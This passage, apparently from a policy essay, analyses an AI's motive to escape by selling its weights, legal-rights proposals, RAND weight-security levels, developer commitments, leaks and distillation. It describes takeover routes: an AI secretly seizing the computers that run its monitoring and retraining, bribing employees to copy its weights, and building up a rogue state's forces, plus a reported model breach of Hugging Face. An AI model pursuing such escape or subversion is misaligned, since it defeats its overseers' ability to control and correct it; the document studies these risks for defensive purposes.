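The states with the strongest motive to help Alice tend to have the least to offer. North Korea has a weak electricity grid and can't easily buy advanced chips. China could supply everything Alice needs, but it has its own capable AI companies, so it has much less reason to take the risk. Shulman argued that an AI could overcome the problem of weak allies by quickly making a small ally's forces so effective that other states wouldn't dare attack it. The AI would have to do this before those states found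 out about the deal, or persuade them not to act.

Shulman did not think an AI would have to escape. The software people use to monitor and retrain an AI runs on computers, often the same ones as the AI. If the AI secretly gained control of those computers, people could go on building more data centres and robots for it while everything seemed to be going well. The AI might do better to stay where it was, because escaping would risk discovery and leave it looking for new hardware. If it stayed, it would have no reason to sell its weights.

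### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, draw a very different conclusion from the value of what AIs could sell. They propose giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They argue that this would make people safer, because an AI that can achieve its goals by trading has less reason to attack.

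Their starting point is a game between humanity and an AI with different goals, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of 3,000. A treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in exchange for some computing time. In the model, each bargain earns each side 3, and the two sides can keep making them indefinitely. After 1,667 bargains each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

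Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means counting future gains for less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each round counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before, an endless series of 3s adds up to more than 5,000 only when that percentage is below 0.06%. That allows a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only 0.7% with one trade a month. The chance that trade will end has the same effect as a discount, so an AI that trades monthly and sees a 1% chance of deletion each month would do better to attack. The payoffs are invented, so these percentages aren't predictions, but they show how confident both sides must be that the peace will last.

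Mutual attack also remains stable after the rights are in place. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading, so the law has to give each side reason to believe the other will keep the bargain. The model treats humanity as a single player, although one company or government could break the peace for everyone.

The proposal also depends on how powerful the AI is. Salib and Goldstein mean it for AIs of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which can't reliably defeat people either. An AI far above that level has nothing to fear from a fight. The proposal also requires trade to stay worthwhile for the AI. Even an AI that is better than people at everything might pay them to do some jobs, so that it can use its scarce chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy or land, which people need to live, it gains more by taking those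 resources than by trading.

Alice would be an awkward first case for giving AIs property and contract rights, because it would be selling weights that belong to Alpha, and a court could hardly enforce that contract without also abolishing Alpha's ownership. The rights would have to exist before the escape to give the AI a reason not to leave. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI that owns property has something a court can take away, whereas one that expects to be deleted whatever it does has no reason to fear punishment. But an AI could also use its property to buy chips, weapons or political influence, and one that started with moderate power could grow until it no longer gained anything from keeping the peace.

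## What the argument implies for guarding model weights

Legal rights might give an AI less reason to escape, and a developer can also make escape harder by guarding the weights. Xu and Shulman don't discuss security, but their argument fairly directly implies that if a copy of the weights is worth billions of dollars, criminals, employees and foreign governments all have a reason to take one, whether or not the AI wants to leave.

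### Who would want a copy

Applying the post's discounts to four months of Claude's recent sales gives a value to a buyer of $500 million to $2.5 billion. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking. One sale near the top of the range would pay for that programme for at least three years. A state also doesn't need to profit from each theft, because, as RAND points out, using existing tools and teams on one more target costs it little.

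An AI that wants to leave could offer an employee a share of the proceeds from selling its weights. Ten million dollars would be a tiny part of the price but more than most people earn in a lifetime. But an employee who can copy the weights can also sell them without the AI and keep everything, so the AI would have to contribute something else, such as a buyer or a way to avoid detection. Some people might help for reasons other than money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists "ideological leaks" among the hard problems of information security.

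The risk of theft also grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of copying the weights for someone else. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 63% with 1,000 people and 3% with 30. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

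### What protection is worth

A security measure is worth the loss from a theft multiplied by how much the measure reduces the chance of theft. Under the post's assumptions about competition, a theft would cost Anthropic $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion of its roughly $10 billion gross profit over four months. A measure that cut the chance of theft in those months from 10% to 5% would therefore be worth between $275 million and $375 million to the company. In the post's example of a monopoly worth $1 trillion, the same measure would be worth a hundred times as much.

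The probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows why a developer might still decide against a security measure. Anthropic's gross profit is about $80 million a day. If the measure delayed each model by a week while rivals kept to their schedules, it would cost about $570 million, more than it saved.

The developer's loss also doesn't measure the harm to everyone else. Part of that loss benefits customers, who pay lower prices because of the added competition. But a thief can run the model without restrictions or monitoring, and RAND notes that this takes only computing power and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. Suppose a theft has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, about a tenth of a year's world output. The expected harm to other people is then $100 billion, at least 13 times Anthropic's own loss. Cutting the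 chance of theft by the same five percentage points would be worth $5 billion to them, but a company that considered only its own losses would refuse to spend $1 billion on it.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, which have become the usual way to rate security. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

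| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
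| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not serving customers |

The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the weights being far larger than the answers sent to customers. The weights can fill terabytes, while a long answer fills a few kilobytes. If a connection carries at most one megabyte a second, sending out two terabytes takes at least 23 days, but customers can still receive well over 100,000 words a second. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate work.

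The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level, and an essay published by the think tank IFP proposes a national sprint to reach SL5 in the United States.

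### What the developers have promised and done

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 standard for securing weights covered most attackers but explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. At the time, Anthropic also had a policy to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, but it dropped this policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind.

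Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once AI can automate the work of large research teams, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing so alone. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* also recommended about SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it doesn't claim to have reached any particular RAND security level. Its main security improvements are due on 1 July 2027, yet it considers it plausible that AI could automate large research teams "as soon as early 2027". The models for which Anthropic recommends SL4 could therefore arrive before it finishes these more ordinary improvements.

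Progress on isolated networks has been faster than Anthropic expected. In May 2026, according to its *Previous goals*, it doubted that they were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though it had put little effort into the physical security they would need. It planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

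The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Whether current agents could escape is no longer a purely theoretical question, since an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework and that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. SecurityBrief Asia reports that OpenAI's new measures include stronger protection and encryption for weights. OpenAI also says it monitors every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. These descriptions are too general to show where the measures fall on RAND's scale.

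Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, gave a less reassuring account in September 2025. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies assume China has probably penetrated their systems already, and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". His account is second-hand and more than a year old, but it fits RAND's view of what stopping a determined state would require.

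### Thefts so far

RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on the internet, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers. Both sets of weights were posted for free, so we can't tell from either leak what a buyer would have paid.

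The clearest court finding concerns secrets other than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal account while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. The material described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

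Outsiders have also gained access to AI companies' systems without reaching model weights. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal message forum the year before and taken details about the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models that weren't part of their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The flaw had been open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

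This short list is weak evidence that weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

### What leaves without the weights

A company that guards its weights perfectly can still lose the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to training techniques and design know-how. An employee can pass on some of these in a short conversation, or a visitor can read them off a screen. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold a complete piece of it. Against the most capable states, a company might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, which would make research much harder.

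Competitors can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, has much larger figures:

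| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The campaign collected Claude's written-out reasoning on tasks such as software engineering, and Alibaba used it to help train three versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic made the attribution itself, and it competes with all five companies.

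Alibaba is quite like Beta in the post, a capable company in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. If it can distill much of Claude's ability from Claude's answers, it has less reason to pay for the weights. But distillation produces only an imitation, and a company has to repeat it for each new model. It also requires access to the model, and Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A developer can protect a model from distillation by keeping it private, but then gives up most of what the model could earn.

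### Reasons to guard weights less, or differently

Because weights lose most of their commercial value within months, each model needs the strongest protection only briefly. That makes burdensome security measures easier to accept, especially before release, when the model has no customers to serve. But the newest model always needs this protection, and an undetected intruder can steal each new model in turn. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon also stays dangerous after it loses its commercial value, at least until openly available models can provide the same help.

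A developer could remove the commercial motive by publishing the weights, since nobody would pay a thief or a rogue AI for a free file. For the same reason, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a published model. But anyone could run a published AI without safeguards, and it would have no need to escape. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, Aguirre (2025) argues that once AGI is widely available, through a deliberate release or a breach, any guardrails are "as good as gone".

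Tight security can also concentrate power. Kokotajlo fears that one to five companies could end up running the AIs that make nearly all important decisions, and that a company might automate its research months before the public found out. Secrecy about methods worsens this more than protecting weights does, because outsiders can test a model thoroughly without having a copy. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on 15 December 2026 for how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.

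Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep weights away from terrorists, but they think the great powers can deter one another from trying to dominate by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They recommend some transparency into data centres to keep that deterrence stable. Security strong enough to keep out every state would probably also make sabotage harder and weaken the deterrent.

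None of this stops an AI that takes over the servers where it already runs, as in Shulman's scenario, because no theft takes place. Controls on insiders could help if they also cover AI systems. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which could expose a model that someone had secretly altered or replaced. The search of the records depends on the AI doing it being trustworthy, and that AI could be a copy of the model under suspicion.
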